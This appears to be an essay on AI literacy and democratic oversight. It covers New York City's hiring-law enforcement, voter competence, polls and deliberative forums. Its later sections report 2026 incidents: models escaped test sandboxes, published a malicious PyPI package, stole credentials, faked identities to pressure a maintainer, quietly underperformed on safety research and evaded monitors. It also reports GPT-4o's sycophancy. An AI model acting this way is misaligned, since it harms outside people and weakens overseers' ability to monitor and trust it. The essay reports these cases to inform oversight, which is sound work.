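In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law in the law's first two years. The audit described the system as "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff had phoned the city's 311 helpline with questions about hiring software, as a member of the public might, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department that enforces the law. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*,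 by the consultants Timko and Schmidt, adds that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

The Comptroller's staff also checked the department's work. The department had reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors and where the company had posted the results. The department may have had reasons to disagree about some of these, but the gap is large. The 32 were also among the companies most willing to comply, since the department had picked them from lists of published audits compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. Neither review covered employers that had published no audits.

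The department answered that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources led it to rely on complaints. Timko and Schmidt describe the number of complaints as extremely low. This could mean that employers were obeying the law, or that people did not know about the law or could not get through by telephone. The Comptroller recommended finding out which, but the department refused to look for violations beyond those that people report. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better training for its staff and clearer instructions for complainants.

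Sources disagree about whether the department can investigate on its own initiative. *Null Compliance* describes the law as giving it no such power, while Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows such enforcement but the department rarely uses it. The review of the 32 companies shows that the department can at least read what employers publish. It doesn't show whether the department can demand records from an employer that has published nothing, the power that would matter most.

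### Where the complaints go missing

A complaint system can receive almost no complaints while many people are being harmed. Suppose, for example, that hiring software wrongly rejects 10,000 people.

| Step | Share who get past it | People left | What would raise the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| They know that software was involved | 20% | 2,000 | A notice sent to every applicant |
| They blame the software | 20% | 400 | Literacy, and figures for whole groups |
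| They complain | 5% | 20 | Simpler forms, help from unions or charities, some literacy |
| The complaint reaches the right desk | 25% | 5 | Trained staff |

Five complaints remain. Only the last percentage is based on the Comptroller's findings, but the point holds even if the others are inexact, because the steps multiply.

Literacy mainly improves the second step. If a successful campaign doubled the share who blame the software to 40 per cent, ten complaints would arrive. Sending every applicant a clear notice would raise the first step to 100 per cent and produce 25 complaints, and sending every complaint to the right desk would produce 20. Doing both without a campaign would produce 100. Literacy would also help with the third step if it taught people they have a right to complain, although a person who needs a job may reasonably spend the time on another application.

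More complaints are not always better evidence. Suppose the same software fairly rejects another 100,000 people, who are just as likely as those rejected unfairly to find out, blame it, complain and get through. They would send 50 complaints, so the desk would receive 55, five of them justified. A campaign that taught everyone that software can discriminate would double both numbers and leave the proportion the same. Even better-informed complainants could not tell whether their own rejection was unfair, because none of them has seen anyone else's result.

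The desk that receives the complaints could check them against the employer's records. If it can demand selection rates for all 110,000 applicants, a single complaint, even a mistaken one, is enough to start an investigation. In the Apple Card case, Hansson's theory was probably wrong, but it led a regulator to examine hundreds of thousands of applications. Without the employer's records, 5,000 complaints would give the desk little more evidence than five.

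Regular inspection would not depend on complaints, but it has the weakness that McCubbins and Schwartz described. An office that inspects 100 of 2,000 employers each year has a 5 per cent chance of reaching any particular one, and about 23 per cent over five years (1 − 0.95⁵). The office could use complaints to decide where to look first. The strongest case for public literacy is that it can guide inspectors who already have the power to see the data.

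New York City is moving slowly in that direction. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools, including those used for hiring, affect employees. Other legislation requires a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability to assess the tools city agencies use and to set up a process for public complaints about them. The office was due by June 2026. In September, Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reported that the city had budgeted for six posts but announced nothing more about the office's work, and still had no formal way for the public to raise concerns about its AI.

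## How much voters need to know

Voters elected the council that passed New York City's hiring law, and they could elect one that gives inspectors more power, but very few of them will ever calculate an impact ratio. In 1788 John Adams, later the second American president, called the people the worst conceivable keepers of their own liberties, because they "can neither act, judge, think, or will". Surveys in which many citizens fail basic questions about government have sustained such doubts about voters' competence.

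The political scientist Arthur Lupia thinks such surveys are the wrong test. Lupia (2004), in *The Democratic Dilemma*, calls a voter competent if she makes the same choice she would have made with more information. She can do this while knowing very little, provided she has something reliable to guide her. Legislators, who face hundreds or thousands of bills, likewise rely on committees, civil servants and experts for guidance on most of them.

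If Adams is right, people who misunderstand feeds and chatbots can't control them by voting, but if Lupia is right, voters mainly need to know whom to follow.

### Five measures on insurance

In November 1988, Californians voted on five rival insurance measures. Rates were high and rising fast, and the legislature was deadlocked. The campaigns spent over $80 million, and the insurance industry paid for most of it, partly through organisations that looked like consumer groups. In *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, Lupia (1994) surveyed voters to test whether they knew what each measure would do and where the industry stood on it.

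The table shows how much two groups of badly informed voters differed from well-informed voters who also knew the industry's position. The sponsors come from the Los Angeles Times' *The Times Poll*.

| Measure | Sponsor | Gap for those who knew the industry's position | Gap for those who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Trial lawyers | 0.5 points | 27.8 points |
| 101 | A legislator and an insurance executive | 2.4 points | 7.7 points |
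| 103 | Ralph Nader, a consumer campaigner | 0.6 points | 49.4 points |
| 104 | Insurance industry | 0 points | 17.8 points |
| 106 | Insurance industry | 2.0 points | 34.8 points |

Badly informed voters who knew that one fact voted almost exactly like the well informed. Only Nader's measure passed.

Lupia's test counted a blank answer as a correct "no", so people could score well by guessing. Scoring only the boxes people ticked, and deducting points for wrong ones, weakens the pattern but doesn't remove it. The gaps widen to between 3 and 8 points for those who knew the industry's position, but they are still larger on every measure for those who didn't, at between 11 and 36 points. The test also covered only what the measures contained, so even the "well informed" may have had little idea of their consequences.

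A later study, *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, found no such benefit. Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins interviewed 1,002 people leaving polling stations in San Diego in November 2008. Proposition 7 would have required California's utilities to generate half their energy from renewable sources by 2025, and the utilities spent almost $30 million opposing it. The interviewers asked people whether they favoured more renewable energy even at higher prices, and several minutes later asked how they had voted on the proposition.

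Overall, 26.4 per cent had voted against their stated preference. Among those who favoured renewable energy, 35.7 per cent voted no, while 12.5 per cent of the others voted yes. Burnett and colleagues think that some people vote no as a defence against complicated measures. Neither knowing the measure's contents nor knowing that the utilities opposed it made a measurable difference to whether votes matched preferences.

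Some of these voters may have wanted renewable energy but thought Proposition 7 a bad way to get it, so the 26.4 per cent may overstate the mistakes. But if they were right, the supporters of renewable energy who voted yes may have been mistaken instead. People voting on AI would face the same difficulty, because they can be sure they want companies to answer for their systems without knowing whether a particular bill would achieve that.

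### Whom to believe

Mathew McCubbins, who worked on both the Proposition 7 study and the earlier account of fire alarms and police patrols, had developed a theory with Lupia of when people learn from advice. A listener has to think that the speaker knows something useful and shares her interests, and the advice helps her only if she is right about both.

A simplified version of their model shows why. A voter has no idea whether a bill on AI would be good for her, so she has a 50 per cent chance of guessing correctly. A speaker who knows the answer tells her the truth if he shares her interests and lies if he doesn't. If there is an 80 per cent chance that he shares them, his advice has an 80 per cent chance of being right. If there is also only a 50 per cent chance that he knows the answer, that falls to 65 per cent (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5), because an uninformed speaker is right half the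 time. If there is only a 50 per cent chance that he shares her interests, his advice is no better than her own guess, however much he knows.

Outside pressure can make a speaker more reliable even when his motives are doubtful. Lupia and McCubbins consider penalties for lying, a chance that somebody will check the claim, and the effort or expense of speaking. Suppose the knowledgeable speaker, who has even odds of sharing the voter's interests, faces a fine that deters three in four would-be liars. His advice would then be right 87.5 per cent of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75).

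They tested the theory with people who earned a dollar for each coin toss they predicted correctly. An adviser called heads or tails, and the experimenters varied whether he profited from the listener's success or failure. When the adviser's interests were in doubt, people followed his advice, and gained from it, only if he faced a large enough penalty for lying or a high enough chance of being checked. In a telephone experiment, 1,464 people heard that a talk show host, Rush Limbaugh or Phil Donahue, supported or opposed spending on prisons. The host's influence depended on whether people thought he understood the subject and usually agreed with them. Sharing his ideology mattered only because it affected those two perceptions.

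AI makes both conditions harder to meet. The people who know most about a system usually work for the company that sells it, and campaigners and academics may have interests of their own, such as donations or research grants. In a 2024 Pew survey, 56 per cent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*. Voters can't tell from these figures whether experts are more hopeful because they understand the technology or because their careers depend on it. Voters also have no single expert opinion to follow, since 44 per cent of the experts didn't share that view.

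A voter could do the opposite of what the industry wants, as many Californians presumably did when they voted on insurance reform in 1988. That works when the industry's interests clearly conflict with hers. But a large AI company might support a licensing law because it fears the technology, or because smaller rivals couldn't afford the licence.

Party labels, the most familiar shortcut, don't help much yet either. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 24 per cent of respondents thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation "about the same" as Donald Trump, the highest share for any of the eight issues asked about. Party lines may be forming, though. Pew Research Center found that the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI fell from 70 per cent in 2024 to 61 per cent in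 2026, while among Democrats it rose by 20 points to 74 per cent. Trump replaced a Democratic president in between, so many people were probably judging who was in charge, not anything they had learned about AI.

The theory suggests that voters would gain more from changing the incentives speakers face than from trying to judge their motives. Fines for false statements about a system's safety would help, as would inspectors who can check company claims. Voters can also learn from what speakers give up to make a claim. An engineer who leaves a well-paid job to warn about a product is more believable than one who praises it on the company's behalf, although the first engineer could still be mistaken.

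### When everyone makes the same mistake

Many people hope that ignorance cancels out, so that a large electorate gets things right even if its members often don't. The French mathematician Condorcet stated a precise version of this idea in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, his theorem assumes that each voter is more likely than not to be right, and that whether one voter is right doesn't affect the chance that another is. Under those assumptions, the chance that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

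If 101 independent voters are each right 55 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. With 1,001 voters, it is right about 99.9 per cent of the time. But if each voter is right only 45 per cent of the time, the majority of 101 voters is right about 16 per cent of the time, and adding voters makes the majority even less likely to be right.

Independence is the harder assumption to satisfy. A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but they may still have read the same misleading article. If the information in circulation is sound on three questions in four, each voter might have a 60 per cent chance of being right on those three and a 40 per cent chance on the fourth, where it is misleading. Each voter is still right 55 per cent of the time overall (0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40), but a majority of 101 voters is right only about 74 per cent of the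 time, compared with 84 per cent if they were independent. Even with millions of voters the figure could never pass 75 per cent, because the majority would be wrong on nearly every misleading question.

A common misconception works like that misleading article. In the Searchlight poll, 45 per cent of Americans thought that a tool like ChatGPT looks up its answers in a database. If a ballot question depended on this and all of them voted the wrong way, the other 55 per cent would have to be right more than 90 per cent of the time to produce a correct majority. These mistakes would all favour the same side, so they would not cancel out as random mistakes largely do. Learning that one voter had made the mistake would also be evidence that the misconception was widespread.

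Shortcuts create the same problem. If all 101 voters follow one expert who is right 70 per cent of the time, each of them does better than the 55 per cent they would achieve alone. But the majority is now right 70 per cent of the time instead of 84, because every vote depends on the same expert's judgment. An electorate does better if its members rely on several good sources that don't all draw on the same information. If most public information about AI comes from a few companies, people who follow different newspapers may still share the same errors.

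The theorem also applies only to questions that have a correct answer. Whether a bill would reduce discrimination in hiring is such a question, but how much convenience people should give up for privacy may not be. In the 2025 survey by Eom and colleagues, Americans thought on average that 57 per cent of the public debate on AI policy should focus on science and 42 per cent on the public's values. A majority can't be wrong about values in Condorcet's sense, and voters know their own values better than engineers do.

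### What the public asks for

American opinion on the broad question of AI regulation is fairly clear in 2026. When Annenberg researchers surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March, 65 per cent said that the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8 per cent said it had done too much. They asked 1,320 people the same question in June and July for *Artificial Intelligence* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026).

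| Share who said the government had done too little | February–March | June–July |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 65% | 68% |
| Democrats | 77% | 80% |
| Republicans | 53% | 58% |
| People who used AI many times or almost every day in the past month | 60% | 63% |
| People who had not used AI in the past month | 67% | 71% |

The overall rise is small enough to be due to chance. Heavy users were somewhat less likely to want more regulation, but a clear majority of them still did, so support for regulation doesn't come only from people who avoid the technology.

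In Pew's February survey, 67 per cent also had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 per cent in 2024, and 59 per cent had little or none in companies to develop and use it responsibly. If the Pew and Annenberg samples represent similar publics, at least 32 per cent of adults wanted more regulation but doubted the government could regulate effectively (65 + 67 − 100). Someone may hold both views, doubting the government because it has done so little.

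Many people also feel that they have no say over AI, which gives them little reason to study a bill. Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026), a poll of 1,000 adults in June, found that most doubted they had any influence over how AI is governed. Pew Research Center's *Many Americans don’t think they have a say whether AI is used* (2026) found a similar feeling about AI in people's own healthcare.

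A legislator can safely conclude from the polls that supporting some regulation would not offend most voters in either party. The polls are much less useful for drafting a bill. One person who answers "too little" may want labels on AI-generated pictures, another a ban on hiring software, and a third fewer data centres. A bill that pleased one of them might do nothing for the others.

Poll answers are less useful when the question is about institutions. When the Annenberg researchers asked in the spring whether the federal government or the states should lead on regulation, 52 per cent chose the federal government, 15 per cent the states, and 33 per cent were unsure. Polls are more useful when they describe a rule that people can picture. In the Verasight poll, 73.7 per cent said that a political campaign should always disclose when it uses AI to write or generate messages. A legislator could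 turn that into a clause, but would still have to decide whether it covers tools such as spelling checkers.

Opinions can also shift quickly when AI affects people directly. Between the two Annenberg surveys, opposition to new data centres in people's areas rose from 49 to 61 per cent. Residents don't need to know how a model works to judge the noise or the electricity bill, and a local council can act on their objections. They have no comparable experience to help them judge whether a safety test is adequate.

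### People who study first

Pollsters can give people more information before asking for their views. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) includes a short account of AI's benefits and the concerns about it in its questionnaire. Deliberative polling, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, goes much further. Organisers recruit a sample that resembles the population, survey it, give it balanced briefing materials, and have people discuss the issues in small groups and question experts. They then survey everyone again, often alongside a control group that did not take part in the discussions. The result estimates what the public would think if it had time to study the question.

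One such poll covered governments' use of AI to decide where refugees should live, run a welfare-to-work programme and inform parole decisions. Stanford CDDRL, a research centre on democracy and development, reports that participants became more supportive overall after learning about the three uses. The comparison with a control group rules out outside events as the explanation. The poll can't show that the extra support was wise, because the briefing could have persuaded people as well as informed them. The result still counts against the idea that people accept AI only when they don't understand it, which the studies linking low literacy with enthusiasm might suggest.

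Learning doesn't simply make everyone more positive. Earlier findings suggest that deliberation can increase optimism about AI, and *Deliberation and AI Optimism*, by Arnesen, Tai and Serban, examines how this effect varies between groups, using a forum that Stanford ran with Meta in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) uses a finer measure, comparing the order of people's opinions before and after discussion in two online polls with 6,342 and 1,529 participants. If three people rate a proposal 3, 5 and 7 out of 10, and later 5, 7 and 9, all the ratings have risen but the order is the same. If they end at 8, 5 and 6, the person who liked it least now likes it most.

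The order of opinions changed more among people who deliberated than in the control groups, and the changes were related to how well reasoned the arguments were. A briefing that merely pushed everyone in one direction would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

Two forums in the autumn of 2025 dealt with current policy. In October, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on AI systems that make decisions about consumers. Another 273 Americans and 67 Coloradans formed the control groups. Participants considered the law's effects on work, healthcare and housing, and what developers and the businesses using their systems should be liable for. These questions are much more useful to a legislator than whether government has done "too little", because participants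 had to consider who should bear which duty.

In November, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents in a forum that the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab ran with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Academics and non-profit organisations checked the briefings for balance, and some of them answered participants' questions. *People Shaping AI*, the lab's account, says participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks but were cautious about medical and financial ones. In discussion, they became open to riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completed it. They also preferred agents to ask users about cultural norms rather than make assumptions.

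Participants reached a usable design rule without understanding how a language model works. But the companies did not promise in the announcement to follow it. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the results underscored the importance of the company's existing priorities. A company that can choose which recommendations to welcome is not accountable to the people who made them. The forum would have been closer to accountability if each company had agreed beforehand to adopt the recommendations or explain publicly why not, and if a regulator could have questioned the explanation.

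Another limit of forums is that they inform only the people who take part. Everyone else votes as before unless they use a forum's conclusions as a shortcut. Those conclusions have some advantages over advice from a company or campaign group, since participants resemble the public and have no product to sell. Whoever writes the briefing still has influence, so outside checks matter. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* reports that moderated discussion among diverse participants appears to reduce polarisation even on contested issues, but the evidence comes from face-to-face meetings, and large forums increasingly meet online.

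A voter who can't attend a forum might ask a chatbot to explain a bill. Researchers had 4,088 Americans discuss policy proposals with six leading language models, and compared the changes in their views with those in earlier deliberative polls on the same 65 proposals. The chatbots tended to move people in the same direction as deliberation had. In the Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, the researchers caution that the comparison assumes another random sample would have changed its mind in much the same way. If the bill is about AI, the chatbot is also the product of a company that the bill would regulate. Its summary may well be fair, but the voter has the same reason to want outside checks on it as on the company's spokesman.

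### Who should do the work

Some critics object to literacy programmes even when they teach people accurately. If software rejects good applicants and the official response is a course on how hiring software works, the applicants must use their own time to correct a fault that the employer could have fixed. Those with the least time and money benefit least. The course also implies that an applicant who loses out should have known better. Knowledge also does not give people choices they lack, since a patient who understands medical AI perfectly may still have no say in whether her doctor uses it.

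Educating voters would also take far more of people's time than running a regulator. A ten-hour course for 100 million adults would take a billion hours. A regulator with 1,000 staff works about 1.8 million hours a year, so it would take about 550 years to work that many. Companies may prefer the course because it costs them little and doesn't require them to change their systems. Participants in the forum on agents asked for better public understanding as well as safeguards, and a company could pay for some classes and claim to have listened.

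Defenders of AI literacy reply that people can use what they learn to check a chatbot's medical advice or spot a scam, which no inspector can do for them. Regulators also depend on voters, since an agency whose work nobody understands is easy to underfund. Knowing more about AI does not necessarily lead people to accept the job of policing it themselves. In the summer Annenberg survey, 91 per cent of heavy users had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, and 63 per cent of heavy users wanted the government to do more.

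The objection is strongest against education programmes that replace duties on operators, and much weaker against those that help people enforce those duties. A useful test is whether the operator would have to change anything if everybody passed the course. Teaching job applicants to write CVs that score well with screening software fails this test. Teaching them that the employer must tell them about the software, and where to complain if the employer doesn't, passes as long as the office that receives the complaint can act on it.

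Institutions can also reduce what voters have to learn. Lupia recommends publicising endorsements and making campaign funding easier to trace. Burnett and colleagues suggest printing more information on the ballot, but warn that whoever writes it gains influence. For a measure on AI, an official guide could list the companies and groups on each side, what each had spent, and who funded them. Voters could read it in a minute, and the state would have to check its accuracy.

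## Whether public understanding can check advanced AI

Premise 5 of the argument for literacy is that what people can do about feeds and chatbots carries over to advanced AI, including systems that developers keep for their own use. The evidence from 2026 is mostly against this premise, though it is clearer about users than about voters. A ballot guide can show voters who is paying for a campaign on AI, but not how an unreleased model behaves.

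### Models the public never uses

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both have models far more powerful than any they have released. The article relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, so readers can't judge their motives. But neither company's quoted reply disputes the gap, and some evidence of it is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years.

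Someone who has used a chatbot every day for a year may know that it writes well and sometimes invents references. That is a fair picture of the product but a poor guide to the company's best system, which is more capable. The product also has safeguards, such as filters that block help with hacking. Developers and official testers often switch these off to measure what a model can do, so they can see abilities that the public does not.

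Released models at least give the public a lower bound on what AI can do. If a chatbot anyone can use finds security holes in a program, the developer's internal model can presumably find more. People who have followed these products for a few years can also see how quickly they improve, which is useful for a voter to know.

Public experience of AI lags behind the newest models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) warns that a model can already be helping staff build its successor while the public record still ends with the previous generation. If employees get a model in January and customers get it in June, public experience is five months out of date on the day of release. Mills also describes a debate over whether to reserve the strongest models for internal use. If that happened, the public would never catch up.

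Ordinary use reveals faults that tests miss. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the pre-release tests had not covered, so OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring. Releasing a dangerous model so that millions of people could look for its faults would be reckless. But as an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." If a company does so, only its employees can notice the model's faults.

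### Who noticed the failures of 2026

Between July and September 2026, the public learned of several cases in which AI agents had acted against real people or organisations without permission.

| What happened | Who found it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models escaped a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | Hugging Face traced the intrusion | July |
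| Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests, starting in January | Anthropic, by searching its own records | 30 July and 9 September |
| Models targeted people on the internet during a British government test | The testers' security staff | 4 August |
| OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board | Unclear, but OpenAI reportedly knew for months | Early September |

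Anthropic began checking its cybersecurity tests for real break-ins only after OpenAI's disclosure. The tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a practice network and retrieve hidden data, the flag. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations in total.

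In one of these runs, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it in about an hour, before PyPI's automated security removed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that company to get further into its systems. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its announcement had not noticed anything.

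The first search missed some test runs with internet access, including a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic found them in August while assembling records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, and then widened the search to about 481 million records. A person reading one a minute without a break would need more than 900 years to get through them. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

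Even with complete records, the company at first got the cause wrong. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models kept describing the targets as simulated in their written reasoning. In September it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on their own statements. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the run and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real barely changed the model's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

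Anthropic now blames a tendency to read evidence in whatever way allows the task to continue, and recklessness in pursuing a task. It had seen milder versions of both in earlier models, but its audits before release had not revealed that they were this severe. The company also tested newer monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the targets as simulated.

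People who had never heard of the tests helped in the British case. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that the AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran 122 times with seven models, deliberately leaving them connected to the internet. In ten runs a model acted against real people or organisations, and nine of those runs used Mythos 5. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and a member of the public who suspected the code opened it only inside a secure environment.

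AISI found the incident because its own security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. The people targeted had judged a piece of code well, but they could not have known that it came from a government test. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. The targets' judgment was a strong example of everyday auditing, and it depended on their knowledge of software.

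Hugging Face is a stronger counterexample, because it disclosed the intrusion itself. Beardslee reports in *Episode II* that the company traced the attack from a malicious dataset to stolen credentials and its internal systems, so victims can detect such attacks, at least if they run a technology platform with a capable security team. The wiki case is less encouraging. Moody (2026) reports in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that the agents created an account that looked like an administrator's by swapping one letter for an almost identical Cyrillic one, and that OpenAI seems to have known about the incident many months before it became public.

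If a user asks a chatbot whether it would do such things, the answer is poor evidence. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the British test in simulation and found that the model frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. Developers' own monitoring also has gaps. OpenAI reported in November, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that its monitors mostly missed this.

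### Predicting a general-purpose system

In the experiment with 25 feeds, people could predict an algorithm when the idea behind it was available, compact and aligned with their own judgement. A general-purpose model might seem to meet all three conditions, since "it does what you ask" is a single, obvious idea that people understand. For most everyday requests, that idea predicts the model's behaviour well.

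The Mythos 5 incident suggests that people's predictions about an AI can fail when it interprets a task much more broadly than they would. Anthropic had asked the model to retrieve a flag. Most people would assume that this did not include trying to obtain cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which the model needed to open an email account and publish a package. Such failures occur in unusual situations, which users seldom see.

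The rule "it does what you ask" is also less simple than it looks, because a system's actions depend on hidden instructions, the tools it can use, any notes it has stored and how its developer trained it. Two people can give the same instruction to the same model in different products and get different actions.

A high prediction score can also hide this problem. Someone who predicted that a model would never attack a real organisation would have been right in 141,000 of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search (99.996 per cent), and wrong only in the six that mattered. In AISI's harder test, the same prediction would have been right in 112 of 122 runs (about 92 per cent). Always guessing "success" in the spacecraft game had the same weakness.

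Lessons about one model don't reliably apply to the next. Anthropic built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident and tested several models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In the original incidents, one model recognised that its target was a real company but continued because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. Another stopped once it recognised that its target was real, but this may have been luck, because it usually continued when researchers reran it.

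Developers could reply that they are trying to give models a stable character, so that users can predict a model's behavior without knowing its parameters. People predicted the toxicity feed in much the same way, and this may be laypeople's best hope of predicting advanced AI. But someone has to check that the character holds in rare and high-stakes situations, and Anthropic calls building tests for this an open research problem. Its own tests had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution.

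### What outside experts may see

If lay people can't detect or predict these failures, they might rely on independent experts who can. METR is probably the organisation best placed to provide that expertise, and its experience in 2026 shows how much a company can control what experts tell the public.

According to Brinsa, METR had access to inside information from 12 August to 29 October so that it could judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic shared unreleased models' benchmark scores and measurements from training, and let METR interview researchers. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models themselves. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, but said that 1.3 times or three times would not have surprised them.

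METR's evaluators say in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that they could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Readers therefore had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal" (quoted in Brinsa).

The company said the redactions were meant to keep out information that could help other developers go faster, and Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. If AI research is accelerating dangerously, publishing instructions for speeding it up would make things worse. But the redactions also protect a commercial advantage, and an outsider can't tell which purpose a particular redaction serves.

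The evaluators gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. Brinsa reports that in August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version included a central estimate just under two and a caveat that the true figure could plausibly be higher. The two statements are consistent, but a voter who read only the public one would have missed the uncertainty, which is what mattered for a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

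Experts have had better access in other assessments, though in each case the company decided to grant it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from agents used inside the companies. METR stated that no redactions were important to its conclusions apart from those it noted. For the break-ins, Anthropic agreed to let METR see records from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information.

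Ajeya Cotra, who writes on AI risk, thinks the emphasis on outside auditors comes too early. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that auditors can verify only claims clear enough to be false, and that companies seldom make such claims about the risk of losing control of AI. There are also no settled methods for measuring that risk. If the evidence behind the judgements stays private, other researchers can't develop the standards auditors would need.

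The redactions make METR's advice less useful as a shortcut for voters. METR has relevant knowledge and no model to sell, which makes it a better adviser than a company spokesman. But in Lupia and McCubbins's theory, advice from someone whose interests are uncertain is more reliable when others might check it, and the redactions leave much less chance of that. METR at least told readers where evidence is missing, so they know that its figure of "about twice as fast" deserves less confidence than one they could trace to published data.

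### When users were right about GPT-4o

Lay perception worked well in one important case. In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, and the chatbot began to flatter users and agree with them to an absurd degree. The BBC reported one user's account that the chatbot had praised them for deciding to stop taking medication. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give answers that please the user at the expense of the truth or the user's interests.

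OpenAI had trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which a set of reward signals scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user ratings in particular can favour agreeable answers.

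A small example shows how an apparently harmless change can tip the balance. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. The main signal gives an honest answer 0.9 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If the ratings count for 40 per cent of the total, the honest answer still wins, by 0.74 to 0.72. If they count for 50 per cent, the flattering answer wins, by 0.75 to 0.70. (The numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published its weights.)

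OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release:

- **Automated tests** of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.
- **Trials with a small number of users** suggested that people liked the new version.
- **Expert testers** who talked to the model at length had not singled out flattery, but some said that it felt slightly off.

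OpenAI went with the favourable numbers despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. The update reached all users by Friday 25 April. By Sunday, after watching usage, internal signals and users' reactions, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

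Users' thumbs-up ratings helped teach the chatbot to flatter, but users also helped expose the problem by posting whole conversations and comparing them, which let others see that it was praising almost everything. Ratings record only whether someone liked an answer, so companies may learn more about a fault from a few hundred people explaining what is wrong than from millions of ratings.

The conditions were unusually favourable for public oversight. Users could see the flattery in a single reply. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, and they could remember how it had behaved a few days earlier. OpenAI could fix the problem easily because it still had the old version, and it had a commercial reason to do so because the behaviour was embarrassing. None of this was true of the break-ins, which happened in private test runs, went unnoticed by their victims and took months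 to come to light.

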